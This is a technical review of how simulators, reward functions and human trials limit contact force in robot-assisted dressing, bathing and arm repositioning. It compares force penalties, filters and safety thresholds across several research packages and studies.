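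Soft tissue is slow to simulate. In a test with one person nodding in an empty scene, the software ran at 507 frames per second with a bare skeleton, 447 with muscles and 87 with soft tissue. At one frame per training step, the ten million steps that each *Assistive Gym* policy received would take about five and a half hours with the skeleton and 32 hours with soft tissue. According to RCareWorld's documentation, the bed-bathing scene is the only ready-made one in which the person has soft tissue by default, so a robot that practises dressing in the standard scene pulls cloth over a hard body. The slower simulation may be the reason most scenes omit soft tissue.

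The package can also cover a surface with simulated skin. Each sensing point returns a force and a position, as shown in the example code in RCareWorld's *Tactile Sensing*. A designer could use these readings to penalize contact over a bony elbow more than contact over muscle, or to estimate local pressure by dividing each force by the area around its sensing point.

The rewards for the package's own baseline policies use none of this. For bathing, the reward at each step subtracts the distance to a target on the elbow and the force at the robot's hand, so it penalizes all force, as in the forearm example. The policy succeeded in 99% of trials, but the success test doesn't require a minimum force either, so this figure shows little about washing.

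For dressing and limb repositioning, the reward contains only the distance to a target, so the robot is not penalized for force. The repositioning policy succeeded 65% of the time, against 8% for arm lifting in *Assistive Gym*. The newer robot moved the arm of a person in a wheelchair rather than on a bed, and it was not penalized for pressing an edge into the skin, so its higher success rate is not evidence that it lifts arms better.

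The bathing policy did transfer to a real person. The researchers set the force range to 0 to 20 N, which the user found comfortable, and put coloured gel on the user's arm for the robot to wipe off. In four of five trials, not counting failures to locate the markers on the arm, the robot reached the elbow without leaving that range. The range again set no minimum force, although the researchers could see whether the robot had wiped off the gel.

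In *PhyRC*, Ye, Silver and colleagues from the same laboratory proposed using the simulator for a competition in dressing and bed bathing at the robotics conference ICRA in 2025. The first round, held in simulation, had drawn 56 teams from 17 countries when they wrote the proposal. The second round was to use real robots and a manikin. The competition's rules matter because they act as a reward, since teams will design their robots to score well.

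In the dressing task, a robot earns points for picking up the garment, getting the hands and head through the right openings, and covering the arms and body. The force it applies does not affect the score, so a team could win by dragging a tight sweatshirt over the manikin's elbows, unless someone halted the trial for safety.

Bathing does take force into account. The main part of the task gives up to 10 points for the share of the body that the robot washes, and up to 25 for the share of contact time in which the force stays within a threshold. A robot that dabs gently at a single spot and then stops earns the full 25 points for force and almost nothing for coverage. One that washes the whole body but presses too hard half the time earns 10 + 12.5 = 22.5. Neither has given good care, but the robot that hardly washed anything scores higher. Ye and colleagues also planned to divide the score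 by the time taken, which, taken literally, would favour the dabbing robot even more.

The contest software has a better definition of acceptable force. RCareWorld's code documentation describes a function that returns the share of "effective" sponge forces, meaning those between 2 and 12. The documentation gives no unit, but newtons seem likely. With this range, a sponge that brushes the skin at 0.5 N no longer counts as washing. But like any count of violations, the function does not distinguish 13 N from 130 N.

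### Rewards for a target force

A newer package replaces the charge for pressing too hard with a bonus for pressing correctly. Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2026), in *Assistax*, give a simulated robot a target force f\*, which is 3 N for scratching and 1 N for tooth brushing. When the tool is close to the right place, the reward for a force f is proportional to

(f/f\*)·exp(−f/f\*)

The first factor rises with force and the second falls, so their product is zero without contact, peaks at f\*, and then declines. A similar factor rewards moving the tool at 0.1 metres per second. The next table gives the force reward as a share of its maximum.

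| Force | Scratching (target 3 N) | Tooth brushing (target 1 N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 N | 38% | 82% |
| 1 N | 65% | 100% |
| 3 N | 100% | 41% |
| 6 N | 74% | 4% |
| 10 N | 32% | 0.1% |
| 30 N | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 100 N | practically 0% | practically 0% |

The formula suits tooth brushing better than scratching. In tooth brushing, a robot that presses with 6 N already loses nearly all of the reward. In scratching, a robot that presses with twice the target force keeps 74% of the reward and one that presses with half the target force keeps 82%, although the two errors are hardly equal to the person being scratched.

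The reward never becomes negative, however hard the robot presses. In scratching, force and speed together earn at most 0.54 points per step. The robot loses those points whether it strikes with 100 N or holds the tool just clear of the skin, and in both cases it still earns up to 1 point per step for being near the target. A well-trained policy should settle near 3 N, where the reward is highest, but the reward does little to discourage a rare violent step on the way. When the force is far above 3 N, easing off also barely increases the reward, a weakness shared by the bell-shaped rewards for wiping tables.

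The basic bathing reward gives the robot 3 points for each step in which the sponge is near the next unwashed spot and the contact force is above zero. It has no target force, so a graze of 0.1 N earns the same as a push of 50 N. The basic reward for lifting an arm with a hook contains only distances and angles.

Hinckeldey and colleagues add a second layer that represents a particular person's preferences. By default, the person prefers a force between 1.5 and 3.5 N, and any force in this band earns the full force bonus. Outside the band, the bonus follows a bell curve centred on 2.5 N, which gives 61% just past either edge, 4% at 5 N and practically nothing at 10 N. The curve also gives 4% at 0 N, so a robot that does not touch the person earns slightly more of this bonus than one that presses with 10 N, which is sensible.

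The band fits some tasks poorly. For tooth brushing, the target force is 1 N, which is outside the default band and earns only 32% of the preference bonus. Pressing with 1.5 N earns the whole bonus and keeps 91% of the brushing reward, so the conflict is mild. Arm lifting is a worse case, because an adult arm weighs 35 N and a hook that carries only a third of that pushes with about 12 N. Hinckeldey and colleagues vary the band from person to person, but its upper edge never exceeds 5 N. Unless the simulated person does most of the lifting, the robot can earn the force bonus only when it is not supporting the arm.

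The bonus also does not depend on where the contact occurs. As written, resting the tool on the person's thigh with 2.5 N satisfies the force preference as well as scratching the itch does. *Assistive Gym* would penalize that contact. The only preference term that can be negative penalizes each new touch after the first, which discourages poking but would also discourage patting the skin dry.

The packages therefore score one step of wiping an arm with a given force quite differently. The entry for *Assistive Gym* at 50 N assumes that the package's cost counts the whole force.

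| Scheme | 0.5 N | 8 N | 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erickson and colleagues, contact cost | 0 | 0 | −2.5 points |
| *RCareWorld*, baseline force term | −0.5 | −8 | −50 |
| RCareWorld, contest range | too light | effective | too hard |
| Hinckeldey and colleagues, basic wiping reward | 3 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| Hinckeldey and colleagues, default force preference | 14% of bonus | practically 0% | practically 0% |

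Each package has its own scale, so points are not comparable between rows. A policy learns from the order within each row. An 8 N stroke is as good as a lighter one in the first row, much worse in the second, the only good choice in the third, and no different from any other in the fourth. A researcher who reports that a robot "learned to bathe a person gently" in simulation has to state which of these definitions of gentleness it learned.

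### People with unfamiliar preferences

A robot in a care home would meet people whose preferences it had not encountered in training. To reproduce this, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained 630 simulated people for each task, with different disabilities and different preferences for force, speed and repeated touching. They then trained a robot with five of them and tested it with the other 625.

The robot did clearly worse with the new people, and almost all the loss came from the preference part of the score. It could still do the task, but not in the way the new person liked, even though its input included that person's preferred ranges and how much each one mattered. A real robot would not be given this information, so it would first have to find out what the care recipient prefers.

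Hinckeldey and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by training the robot with the five partners who cared most about speed, so training did little to reward learning what to do for someone who cared mostly about force. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers used more training partners or chose them at random. This suggests that variety in training matters at least as much as the exact formula. A designer who tests a contact cost only on the simulated people used in training will overestimate how well it works.

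Some simulated pairs were incompatible for another reason. When Hinckeldey and colleagues paired robots with simulated people from other training teams, one person in the tooth-brushing task did well only with the robot it had trained with. The two had presumably learned a routine specific to that pair, such as a particular turn of the head. Such routines could also have inflated the results with helpful partners in *Assistive Gym*, where each simulated person was paired only with the robot it had trained with.

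### Learned rewards and awkward movements

So far a designer has written every reward by hand. The alternative is to learn the reward from people, who watch pairs of trials and choose the one they prefer. A program then fits a reward function that gives the preferred trials higher scores. This looks attractive for contact because most people can tell which of two washes looks gentler, but few could say how large the penalty for each newton of force should be.

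In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Jeremy Tien and colleagues examined how rewards learned from preferences can fail. Their tasks included feeding and scratching from *Assistive Gym*. The learned rewards predicted preferences between new pairs of trials with very little error, but policies trained on them could perform badly by the true reward. Training had pushed the robot into situations that were unlike the examples and had a high learned reward but a low true one.

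If the gentle wipes in every example were also slow, a reward for slowness would predict people's choices perfectly, but a robot trained on it might learn to lean on the arm slowly with its full strength. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features like slowness made this problem worse, as did mistakes in the stated preferences and missing information about the situation. Missing information is a particular concern in care because a single force reading at the robot's hand leaves out much of what makes contact harmful. Predicting people's choices well is therefore weak evidence that a contact cost is safe to optimise, so the designer also has to train a policy on it and measure the resulting forces.

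A robot with a correct reward can still fail when a person moves in ways it has not encountered. One way to find dangerous movements is to train a simulated person to make the robot fail, but without constraints this person tends to find contortions that no care recipient would make. In *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, also from 2023, Jerry Zhi-Yang He and colleagues trained the simulated person to lower the robot's reward while a second network judged how human the movements looked. They varied the balance between lowering the reward and looking human to trace how badly the robot could do at each level of naturalness.

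On a task from *Assistive Gym*, this method uncovered failures that were hard to find by hand. He and colleagues also compared its results with failures that occurred when people interacted with the robot, and found evidence that it predicts how a policy will perform in use. The method is more useful than random tremor for testing contact costs. A designer could search for human motions that produce high force instead of low reward, to find ordinary movements, such as a shrug or reach, that trap a sponge against the ribs.

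### How far simulated contact can be trusted

The published baselines make little use of simulation's speed to check for safety. Both *Assistive Gym* and *RCareWorld* report results from 100 trials per trained policy. A policy that hurts the person in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of hurting no one in 100 trials. Hinckeldey and colleagues measured *Assistive Gym* running about 97 steps of bathing per second on one processor. At 200 steps per trial, the 3,000 harm-free trials needed to show a rate of harm below one in a thousand would take less than two hours.

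All the baseline policies in the three packages also use standard algorithms that maximise a single reward, without a constraint. In *RCareWorld*, the safety threshold for bathing is used to judge success but is not part of the training reward. These baselines therefore provide no evidence on whether a constraint would control force on a simulated body better than a penalty.

Running more trials cannot correct errors in how a simulator models contact. *Assistive Gym* and *Assistax* both build people from simple rigid shapes. A rigid tool touches a rigid arm at only a few points, however hard the robot presses. On a real forearm, the flesh compresses and the contact area grows, so doubling the force usually less than doubles the average pressure. A rigid-body simulator can still calculate total force reasonably well, but its pressure values depend heavily on how the software assigns an area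 to those few points. This particularly weakens the pressure term, which matters most in arm lifting.

Hinckeldey and colleagues chose rigid bodies for speed. They report up to 412 times as many steps per second as *Assistive Gym*, although they compare 1,024 parallel simulations on a graphics processor with one on an ordinary processor. To save more time, they switch off collisions between parts that are unlikely to meet. If those parts do meet, they pass through each other without any force, so a policy can learn a movement that would drive part of a real robot into the person. The robot also senses force only at its tool, so it would not detect its forearm pressing on someone's chest.

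Simulating soft tissue is only a partial improvement. *RCareWorld* assumes that tissue responds the same way in every direction, unlike real skin and muscle. It calculates deformation with a fast method instead of a slower, more established one, and plans to adopt another that prevents bodies from passing through each other. Its published picture of forces in the tissue uses a scale from 0 to 1, so it shows where the load is greatest but not how many newtons or kilopascals the skin bears.

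Cloth is even harder to simulate because the force of a sleeve on an arm depends on how the fabric stretches, folds and rubs against skin. A small error in any of these can determine whether a simulated sleeve slides past the elbow or catches on it. Because of the cloth, training one dressing policy in *Assistive Gym* took about six days, compared with two hours for a scratching policy. Erickson and colleagues do not compare the simulated garment forces with measurements from a real sleeve. *Assistax* has no dressing task because detailed or deformable objects slow it down too much.

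Policies trained in simulation can nevertheless work on real people. In *Generative Simulation for Policy Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate varied rooms, bodies, postures and robot movements from a short written request. Their simulated person has a rigid skeleton and a soft exterior that can be switched off to save time. Robots trained only on this material scratched and bathed people in a user study with success rates above 80%, and coped with some unplanned movements. But the robot learns by imitating planned movements, not from a contact cost. Each point in a plan specifies the tool's position, angle and speed, and whether it should touch the person, but not how hard. The study is therefore good evidence that a robot can learn where to touch in simulation, but much weaker evidence that it can learn the right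 force there.

The weights are the least realistic part. Erickson and colleagues present theirs as a baseline set of human preferences and do not derive them from measurements of pain, injury or comfort. For a one-armed robot, their formula treats 1 N of force in the wrong place as being as bad as moving a hand 2 cm per second faster, but nothing known about the body supports this equivalence. Hinckeldey and colleagues likewise give no physiological reason for using 3 N in scratching or for ending the band at 3.5 N. A simulator can show precisely whether a policy conforms to these numbers, but not whether conforming to them would keep a person with thin skin, a stiff shoulder or no feeling in the arm safe.

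## Dressing trials with people

A cost function for dressing has to evaluate the forces that reach the skin through cloth, but simulators reproduce these forces badly. Several research groups have therefore measured them on volunteers and used the measurements to limit how hard the robot pulls.

### Why a snag is hard to penalise

Some of the force when a robot pulls a sleeve onto an arm comes from needed contact. The garment has weight and rubs against the skin as it slides, so a few newtons at the gripper may only mean that the sleeve is moving up the arm as it should.

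A snag begins much like a successful pull. Suppose the cuff catches on the elbow while the gripper carries on towards the shoulder at 2 cm per second. If the cloth has 4 cm of slack, the force does not change for two seconds, and the gripper and the upper part of the garment move exactly as they would in a successful pull. During that time there is no rise in force to penalise, although the robot is already making the movements that will cause one. If the taut cloth then resists with 4 N for each further centimetre, the force climbs by 8 N per second and passes 15 N just under two seconds later.

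Sun (2024), in *Leveraging Vision, Force Sensing, and Language Feedback for Deformable Object Manipulation*, reports that sleeves caught on volunteers' arms and that this is difficult to detect with a camera. Sleeves caught less often in simulation, where the garments stretched more and slid on even when the robot pulled from high above the arm.

### Predicting the force before pulling

An early approach was to predict the force a movement would apply before making it. In *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2018), Erickson, Clever and colleagues did this without images of the arm or garment, and tested one arm pose and one garment. Sun later tested the method in simulation with varied poses and garments. It covered 11% to 37% of the upper arm, depending on the range of poses, while a policy that used camera data covered 55% to 75%.

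Sun and colleagues combined force prediction with vision in the Force-Constrained Visual Policy. It has two parts, which they trained on different data.

The first part is a vision policy. A depth camera records the garment and the arm as a cloud of points in space, and the policy chooses a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning in simulation, on many body shapes, arm poses and garments. Most of its reward comes from the length of arm that the sleeve has covered. Sun lists the other terms, which include a loss of 0.01 points whenever the gripper comes within 1 cm of the arm, and this force penalty:

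penalty = 0.001·max(0, f − 1000)

The force f is in simulator units that do not correspond to newtons. Sun chose a threshold of 1,000 because simulated cloth starts to pass through the arm at about that force. The threshold therefore reflects a limit of the simulation and may not be close to the force that would hurt a person.

The second part is a force model, which the researchers trained on data from real people because they did not trust simulated garment forces. It takes the point cloud, the last five force readings from the robot's wrist and a proposed movement, and predicts the force that the movement will produce. The data came from 264 trials with 11 volunteers. In a third of the trials the vision policy worked alone, in another third the robot mixed in random movements, and the rest used a force filter trained on the same volunteer's earlier trials. This variety matters because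 a model trained only on smooth dressing has little basis for predicting a snag.

During dressing, the robot combines the two parts at every step:

1. It samples a set of possible movements, most of them from the vision policy and about one in ten at random.
2. The force model predicts the force that each movement would produce.
3. The robot rejects every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 N.
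4. From the rest, it makes the movement that the vision policy rates as most probable.

This constraint applies at each step during use instead of during training. It limits only the predicted force, so the real force can still exceed 5.4 N when the prediction is wrong. In 4% of steps in the later study, every sampled movement had a predicted force over the limit, so the robot used the one with the lowest.

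### The filter against a penalty and a Lagrangian method

Before testing the filter on people, Sun and colleagues compared it with other methods in two versions of a simulator, with cloth that behaved differently in each. Most of the methods learned in the first version and then adapted to the second, which stood in for the real world. The threshold was 40 simulator units.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force (simulator units) | Trials needed in second version |
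|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy with force filter | 0.74 | 2.65 | 225 |
| Vision policy alone | 0.77 | 45.45 | 0 |
| Lowest predicted force, no vision policy | 0.51 | 36.10 | 225 |
| Vision and force policy, penalty above threshold | 0.58 | 7.51 | 7,987 |
| Vision policy with learned corrections, penalty above threshold | 0.77 | 24.60 | 8,190 |
| Vision and force policy, Lagrangian method | 0.52 | 4.83 | 8,278 |

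The table includes a fairly direct comparison of a fixed penalty with the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The two vision and force policies used the same inputs and differed mainly in how training treated force. The Lagrangian version had about a third less excess force. It also dressed slightly less of the arm, but that difference means little because results varied widely between trials (standard deviations of about 0.4). The difference in force is more interesting, though a heavier fixed penalty might have achieved the same reduction.

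How the policy was built had a larger effect. The policy that learned corrections to the vision policy was also penalised for force above the threshold, yet its excess force was more than three times that of the other penalised policy. The penalty formula alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a trained robot will pull.

Always choosing the forward movement with the lowest predicted force also worked badly. It dressed half the arm and produced almost as much excess force as the vision policy alone. A series of gentle movements can presumably still lead the sleeve to a place where it catches.

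The filter's clearest advantage is that it needs less data. A real dressing trial lasts 40 to 60 seconds, so 8,000 trials would mean roughly 90 to 130 hours of pulling sleeves onto people, much of it while the policy was still learning. The 225 trials for the filter would take three or four hours. The researchers could not reasonably collect the larger amount, so they did not test the penalised and Lagrangian policies on people, and the comparison was made only in simulation.

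### Ten people and 240 trials

Ten new volunteers each took part in 24 trials. The robot pulled on a short-sleeved hospital gown or a long-sleeved cardigan while the volunteer held one of three arm poses. With the filter, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for the vision policy alone. The average excess force above 5.4 N fell from 0.39 N to 0.089 N. A version that mixed in random movements without filtering them also covered 71%, with an average excess of 0.34 N, so the random movements do not explain the improvement.

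The filter slightly reduced the share of the arm dressed in simulation but increased it in the trials with people. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference to snagging. The vision policy often drifted into positions where the real garments snagged, which seldom happened with the stretchier, more slippery simulated ones. By rejecting movements that would raise the force, the filter also steered the robot away from snags. A limit on force can therefore help the robot dress someone, at least when it allows enough force to move the sleeve.

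The volunteers also preferred the filter. On a seven-point scale, their median answer for it was 6 ("agree") to statements that the robot had dressed the arm, that its force was appropriate and that the process was comfortable. These ratings differed from those of both other methods by a statistically significant amount.

The force results are less reassuring about rare hard pulls. An average excess of 0.089 N could mean that the force was slightly too high fairly often, or that 99% of steps were within the limit and 1% reached 14.3 N. The published distribution shows most forces below 5.4 N, but the average, like a limit on average cost, can hide a violent pull. The number of trials is also small. Even if none of the 80 trials with the filter hurt anyone, that would be compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 3.7%, and trials with the same ten people provide less information than 80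 independent ones.

### Where 5.4 N and 15 N came from

Sun and colleagues describe 5.4 N as an empirical value. They took it from the forces in successful and safe dressing trials and thought it would be comfortable. This is a sensible way to find a force that can get a sleeve on, but a weaker way to find the force at which harm begins, because the value reflects how hard the robot happened to pull in trials that went well.

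The ratings only partly support the choice of limit. Every volunteer had the same limit, so the study can't show whether 3 N would have felt better or 8 N just as good. The limit also doesn't account for contact area. A cuff hooked on the edge of a thumb could press with 5.4 N on 1 cm², which is 54 kPa.

A separate safety stop ended a trial if the measured force exceeded 15 N. This threshold is nearly three times the filter's limit, which allows for some filter errors without ending the trial. Sun and colleagues do not explain the figure or connect it to any measurement of pain or injury.

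The right limit probably also depends on the clothes. In a further simulation, the researchers trained the force model on 40 garments of different elasticity and tested it on 10 others. The average excess rose from 2.21 to 4.13 units, still far below the 38.8 units with the vision policy alone. All the volunteers wore short-sleeved T-shirts, so the researchers have not tested the robot pulling a jacket over a long-sleeved shirt.

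### When the arm moves

In all these trials the volunteers held their arms steady. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* describes a system for people who move. Its developers, some of them from the same Carnegie Mellon group, first had a vision policy dress eight people who moved their arms, in 192 trials, and then retrained the policy on the recordings. The retrained policy also takes measured force as an input, so it can respond differently to two similar images when the sleeve is tight in only one of them.

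To measure progress from camera images, the developers trained a reward model on 8,000 comparisons between pairs of images. For half of these, an AI model that interprets images labelled which one appeared to show the jacket further on. For the other half, the developers used a time rule that preferred the later image in a trial. The time rule fails when a sleeve is stuck, because it ranks a sleeve caught for ten seconds as better dressed than one caught for five. The developers used both kinds of comparison because of this problem. In a test with three people, the policy trained on the mixture covered 73% of the upper arm, compared with 61% for the time rule alone and 66% for the AI labels alone.

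They then added 0.1 times the following force term to the progress reward:

force term = −min(1, f/8)²

A force of 2 N reduces the reward by about 0.006 points, 4 N by 0.025 and 8 N by 0.1. The penalty stops growing at 8 N, so 18 N also reduces the reward by only 0.1, the same fault as in the capped penalty for washing. The term also slightly penalizes the force that any sleeve needs, because no range of force below the cap is exempt.

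The penalty stops rising at 8 N, a cap the developers chose because it was the 95th percentile of the forces in their own recordings. One reading in twenty was therefore at or above the cap, and those readings are the most likely to come from snags. The cap also depends on how the robot behaved during the recordings. If the original policy had pulled harder, the cap would have been higher and the penalty for a given force smaller.

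The progress reward may discourage snags more than the penalty does, because a sleeve caught on the elbow covers no more of the arm. The developers did not test the progress reward without the penalty, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

The researchers tested the policy on 12 people in 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. Some of the participants' movements imitated everyday actions, such as waving, using a phone and scratching the head. On average, the sleeve covered 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. In the trials that allowed a direct comparison, participants rated the new policy higher on force and comfort than the vision policy or the force filter. The researchers measured success by the length of arm covered and by ratings, not by force, so the study does not show that the penalty made the robot gentler. A trial ended if the force exceeded 18 N. The researchers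 cite the earlier study for this limit, but that study stopped at 15 N and gave no reason.

The policy did worst when people lowered their arms, covering only 40% of the upper arm compared with 87% when they waved. The lowered arm was almost hidden from the camera, and some participants struggled against the narrow sleeve and dragged the garment and gripper down. In those cases much of the force came from the person. A cost that attributes every high force reading to the robot would penalise it for a pull it didn't start. The robot still has to respond, probably by following the arm down.

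Filtering by predicted force did little to improve dressing once the arm moved. In simulations with 14 arm movements, the vision policy covered 36% of the upper arm without a filter and 37% with one, while the new policy covered 64%. The filter predicts the result of the robot's next movements from the arm's current position and recent forces. If the person then drops an elbow, a movement predicted to produce 4 N may produce much more. The filter also mostly selects from movements that the vision policy proposes. If these all lead towards where the arm used to be, rejecting the most forceful ones will not get the sleeve on. The comparison measured only dressing, so the filter may still have reduced the force on the simulated arm.

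### Other ways to limit force

The robot in *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* follows written rules instead of a learned cost. It flags a possible snag at 15 N and pauses for help at 35 N. If the wearer can't free the cloth, the robot tries pulling back or gives up. The researchers set these two limits after an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy people imitating the arm postures of stroke patients. The limits are better grounded than a percentile of the robot's own forces because they reflect skilled dressing and what the participants found comfortable.

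Two healthy members of the research group tested the robot with deliberate snags. They or the robot resolved 45 of the 54 severe snags. In three trials without the rules, the force reached 40 to 60 N and the wearer had to press the emergency stop each time. The wearer could also report pain, which made the robot slow down. Slowing down gives the person more time to react, but it does not loosen a tight sleeve. Two of the three pain trials ended when the wearer asked the robot to slow down further and it could not.

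Liu, Han and Wang (2026), in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation*, use a real-time model of a coat to plan the movements of two robot arms. They wanted to limit the force on the body directly, but that force is hard to optimise because the area where cloth touches skin changes constantly. Their slower controller instead adds a safety loss that penalises the force between the grippers and the coat. This controller takes several seconds to compute each plan, which is too long to react to a moving person.

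A faster controller therefore corrects the plan ten times a second and replaces the safety loss with constraints on the cloth's position. One set keeps the distances between the sleeve openings and the grippers within what the fabric can span. Another limits how far and how fast a sleeve can shift sideways from the arm. These limits are easy to check, but none of them limits force directly. A stiff coat can pull hard while stretching very little, so the same limit on stretch permits different forces in different fabrics.

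The sideways limits also deliberately let the coat pull on the wearer's arm. After the first sleeve is on, the robot uses this pull to bring the other arm within reach of its sleeve. The pull is needed contact if the wearer's shoulder is supple, but it could be the most dangerous part of the task if the shoulder is stiff. Liu and colleagues report the coat's internal forces from their simulation but do not measure the force on the wearer.

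*Dressing in Motion* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion policy on 210 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot and the wearer kept still. The policy starts with random numbers and refines them into a short series of movements. To follow a moving arm, the program compares successive camera images of the bare skin next to the sleeve and shifts the planned movements to match. In trials with nine people, it dressed 88% of the arm on average. Without the motion correction, it did about as well with a vest or shirt, but with a windbreaker the share of the arm it dressed fell from 83% to 50%.

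The policy in *Dressing in Motion* has no force input and no force cost. The only limits are safety thresholds of 120 N at the tool, about the weight of a 12 kg suitcase, and 20 kg·m/s for the robot's momentum, equal to that of a 10 kg mass moving at 2 metres per second. Participants rated the policy more comfortable than the other methods, so following the arm closely probably prevents many hard pulls. But if the sleeve catches, the policy does not respond to the rising force.

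| System | How it limits force | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Force-Constrained Visual Policy | Rejects movements above a predicted 5.4 N; stops at 15 N | Forces in successful trials; no reason given for the stop |
| Force-Modulated Visual Policy | Penalty that grows up to 8 N; stops at 18 N | 95th percentile of its own data; reference to the earlier study |
| Hybrid control | Flags a snag at 15 N; pauses at 35 N | A therapist's dressing of healthy people |
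| Coat dressing | Penalty on gripper force in slow plans; limits on cloth stretch and shift in fast ones | The coat's dimensions and chosen thresholds |
| *Dressing in Motion* | Safety thresholds of 120 N and 20 kg·m/s | No reason given |

A pull of 14 N is normal for the hybrid system but more than twice the force filter's limit. Garments and sensors differ between laboratories, and readings at the wrist only approximate the force on the arm, but these differences seem unlikely to explain the whole range from 5.4 to 120 N. The researchers also set limits for different purposes, such as keeping the person comfortable, detecting a snag or preventing a collision.

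### From young volunteers to care recipients

Participants who tested the Force-Constrained and Force-Modulated policies were 19 to 39 years old. The volunteers who supplied data for the force model were 22 to 50. An earlier test of the vision policy, with 17 people, included nobody over 29. *Dressing in Motion* gives its participants' heights but not their ages, and Liu and colleagues give neither the number of users nor their ages.

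Ability may matter more than age. These volunteers could raise an arm, hold it still for a minute and move it when asked. Even so, most participants in Sun's earlier study had sore arms after 30 trials, and the people who moved their arms for the Force-Modulated policy also became tired. A care recipient with a weak shoulder might not manage one trial. When the developers recorded arm movements for the Force-Modulated policy, they also asked people to move more slowly than they naturally would, which nobody can do during a spasm.

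Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers were younger than the people likely to need the robot. They argue that because the force model worked on new people in the same age range, a model trained on older people should work on other older people. The evidence that the model worked on new people is good. Its average prediction error was 0.006 N for the people in the training data and 0.048 N for the ten new ones, which is still tiny compared with the limit.

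The second half is plausible for predicting force, but it does not settle what the limit should be. Retraining would help the robot predict more accurately when it is about to pull with 5.4 N on an older person's arm, but it would not show whether that arm can tolerate 5.4 N. Calculating a new limit from successful trials with older people would not fully solve this either, since a trial can count as successful even if it hurt someone who could not say so.

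Collecting the data is also harder with frail people. The recordings must include some hard pulls so that the model can learn what precedes a high force. Healthy volunteers can accept a few random movements with a stop at 15 N, but an ethics committee might reasonably refuse this for people with fragile skin or a painful shoulder. Researchers could perhaps start with the existing model and add a few gentle trials, though nobody in these studies has tried this.

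The reply is weakest for people who cannot keep still. For the simulations with moving arms, the researchers trained a new force model in the same simulator they used for testing, but the filter still raised the share of the upper arm dressed by only one percentage point. Retraining on people with tremor or spasticity could have the same problem, because the force would still depend on movements the model cannot predict.

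## Bathing, feeding and repositioning trials

The right force limit depends on the task and on what the robot is holding. A 10 N limit may work for putting a hospital gown on someone, but it would interrupt a firm wash, stop a fork near the eyes far too late, and prevent the robot from lifting the person's arm.

### A higher stop for a softer tool

In *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing*, Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2019) used one robot for both tasks. The robot held a tool with six copper pads, which sense a nearby limb through cloth by measuring changes in an electric field. A neural network estimated the limb's position and angle from the readings. When pulling on the sleeve of a hospital gown, the robot kept the tool 5 cm above the arm and stopped if the force exceeded 10 N. For washing, the researchers attached a wet washcloth under the pads,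 reduced the distance to 1 cm so that the cloth pressed on the skin, and raised the force limit to 20 N.

The force limit was doubled from 10 N to 20 N because a large, soft cloth spreads the load. If the cloth touches 40 cm² of the arm, the average pressure at the 20 N stop is 5 kPa. A cuff that catches on 2 cm² of the elbow presses with 50 kPa at the 10 N stop, so the lower force limit permits ten times the pressure. The cloth loses this advantage if it slips and the tool's edge touches the skin.

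The robot wiped the arms and legs of four able-bodied adults aged 18 to 27. It applied less than 6 N on average and removed all the visible powder in 13 of 16 trials. The controller regulated only the tool's distance and angle, not the force, which depended on how far the cloth, the flesh and the robot's loosely controlled joints gave way. If together they resist with 5 N per centimetre, a robot that holds the tool 1 cm too low presses 5 N harder. The published forces are averages over all participants, so they could hide brief pushes well above 6 N.

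### Controlling the force directly

RABBIT, the bathing robot from Madan and colleagues, regulates force as well as position. Once its tool touches the skin, the controller gives the desired force priority over the planned position in the pressing direction, while the tool continues along its path. If the person's arm lies 1 cm lower than the robot estimated, the tool follows it down instead of losing contact. The researchers also made the robot stiffer for washing and rinsing than for patting the skin dry.

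This control depends on touch sensors in the gripper's fingers, which can be noisy, so the sprung washing tool provides a second safeguard that needs no sensor. Its lower plate hangs on four soft springs, and wire ropes limit how far it can slide sideways. If the springs have a combined stiffness of 3 N per centimetre, a 1 cm error changes the force by 3 N before the software reacts.

Madan and colleagues tested RABBIT on the forearms of 12 people. Eleven had no mobility limitations and were 24 years old on average. The twelfth was 45 and had lived with multiple sclerosis for 26 years. The robot started with the same preset force for everyone, and the researchers adjusted it if the person found it uncomfortable. This procedure finds a force the person accepts, though not necessarily the one they prefer. The paper reports the result in ratings, not newtons, so other designers cannot take a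 force limit from it.

Participants rated their comfort during the full wash at 4.83 out of 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.58. With 12 whole-number answers, these figures are possible only if eleven people answered 5 and one gave a neutral 3. The average rating for performance was lower, at 4.33.

The participant with multiple sclerosis said the worst discomfort came from soap and water left under the arm. A cost function that penalizes only excess force would miss this discomfort.

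### Washing the underside

A flat tool needs many passes to clean around a limb. In *SkinGrip*, Liu, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2024) built two soft fingers that curl around an arm or leg and move a foam layer and a washcloth along it. They tested the fingers against a flat, rigid tool in 96 trials with 12 able-bodied adults. The soft fingers removed 88.8% of the shaving cream from arms and 81.4% from legs, compared with 63.4% and 55.4% for the rigid tool. On the underside of the arm, the rigid tool removed only 38.7%. All 12 participants preferred the soft fingers and gave them median safety and comfort ratings of 7 out of 7, compared with 6 for the rigid tool.

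More contact did not make the wash less comfortable, but it makes the force harder to measure. When two fingers squeeze an arm from opposite sides, their forces largely cancel, so a force sensor at the robot's wrist could read almost zero however tight the grip. The pressure of a band around a limb is roughly

p = T/(r·w)

where T is the tension in the band, r the limb's radius and w the band's width. A band 3 cm wide around an arm with a radius of 4 cm presses with about 4 kPa at a tension of 5 N, and with about 42 kPa at 50 N. A cost based on net force would treat the two grips as equal.

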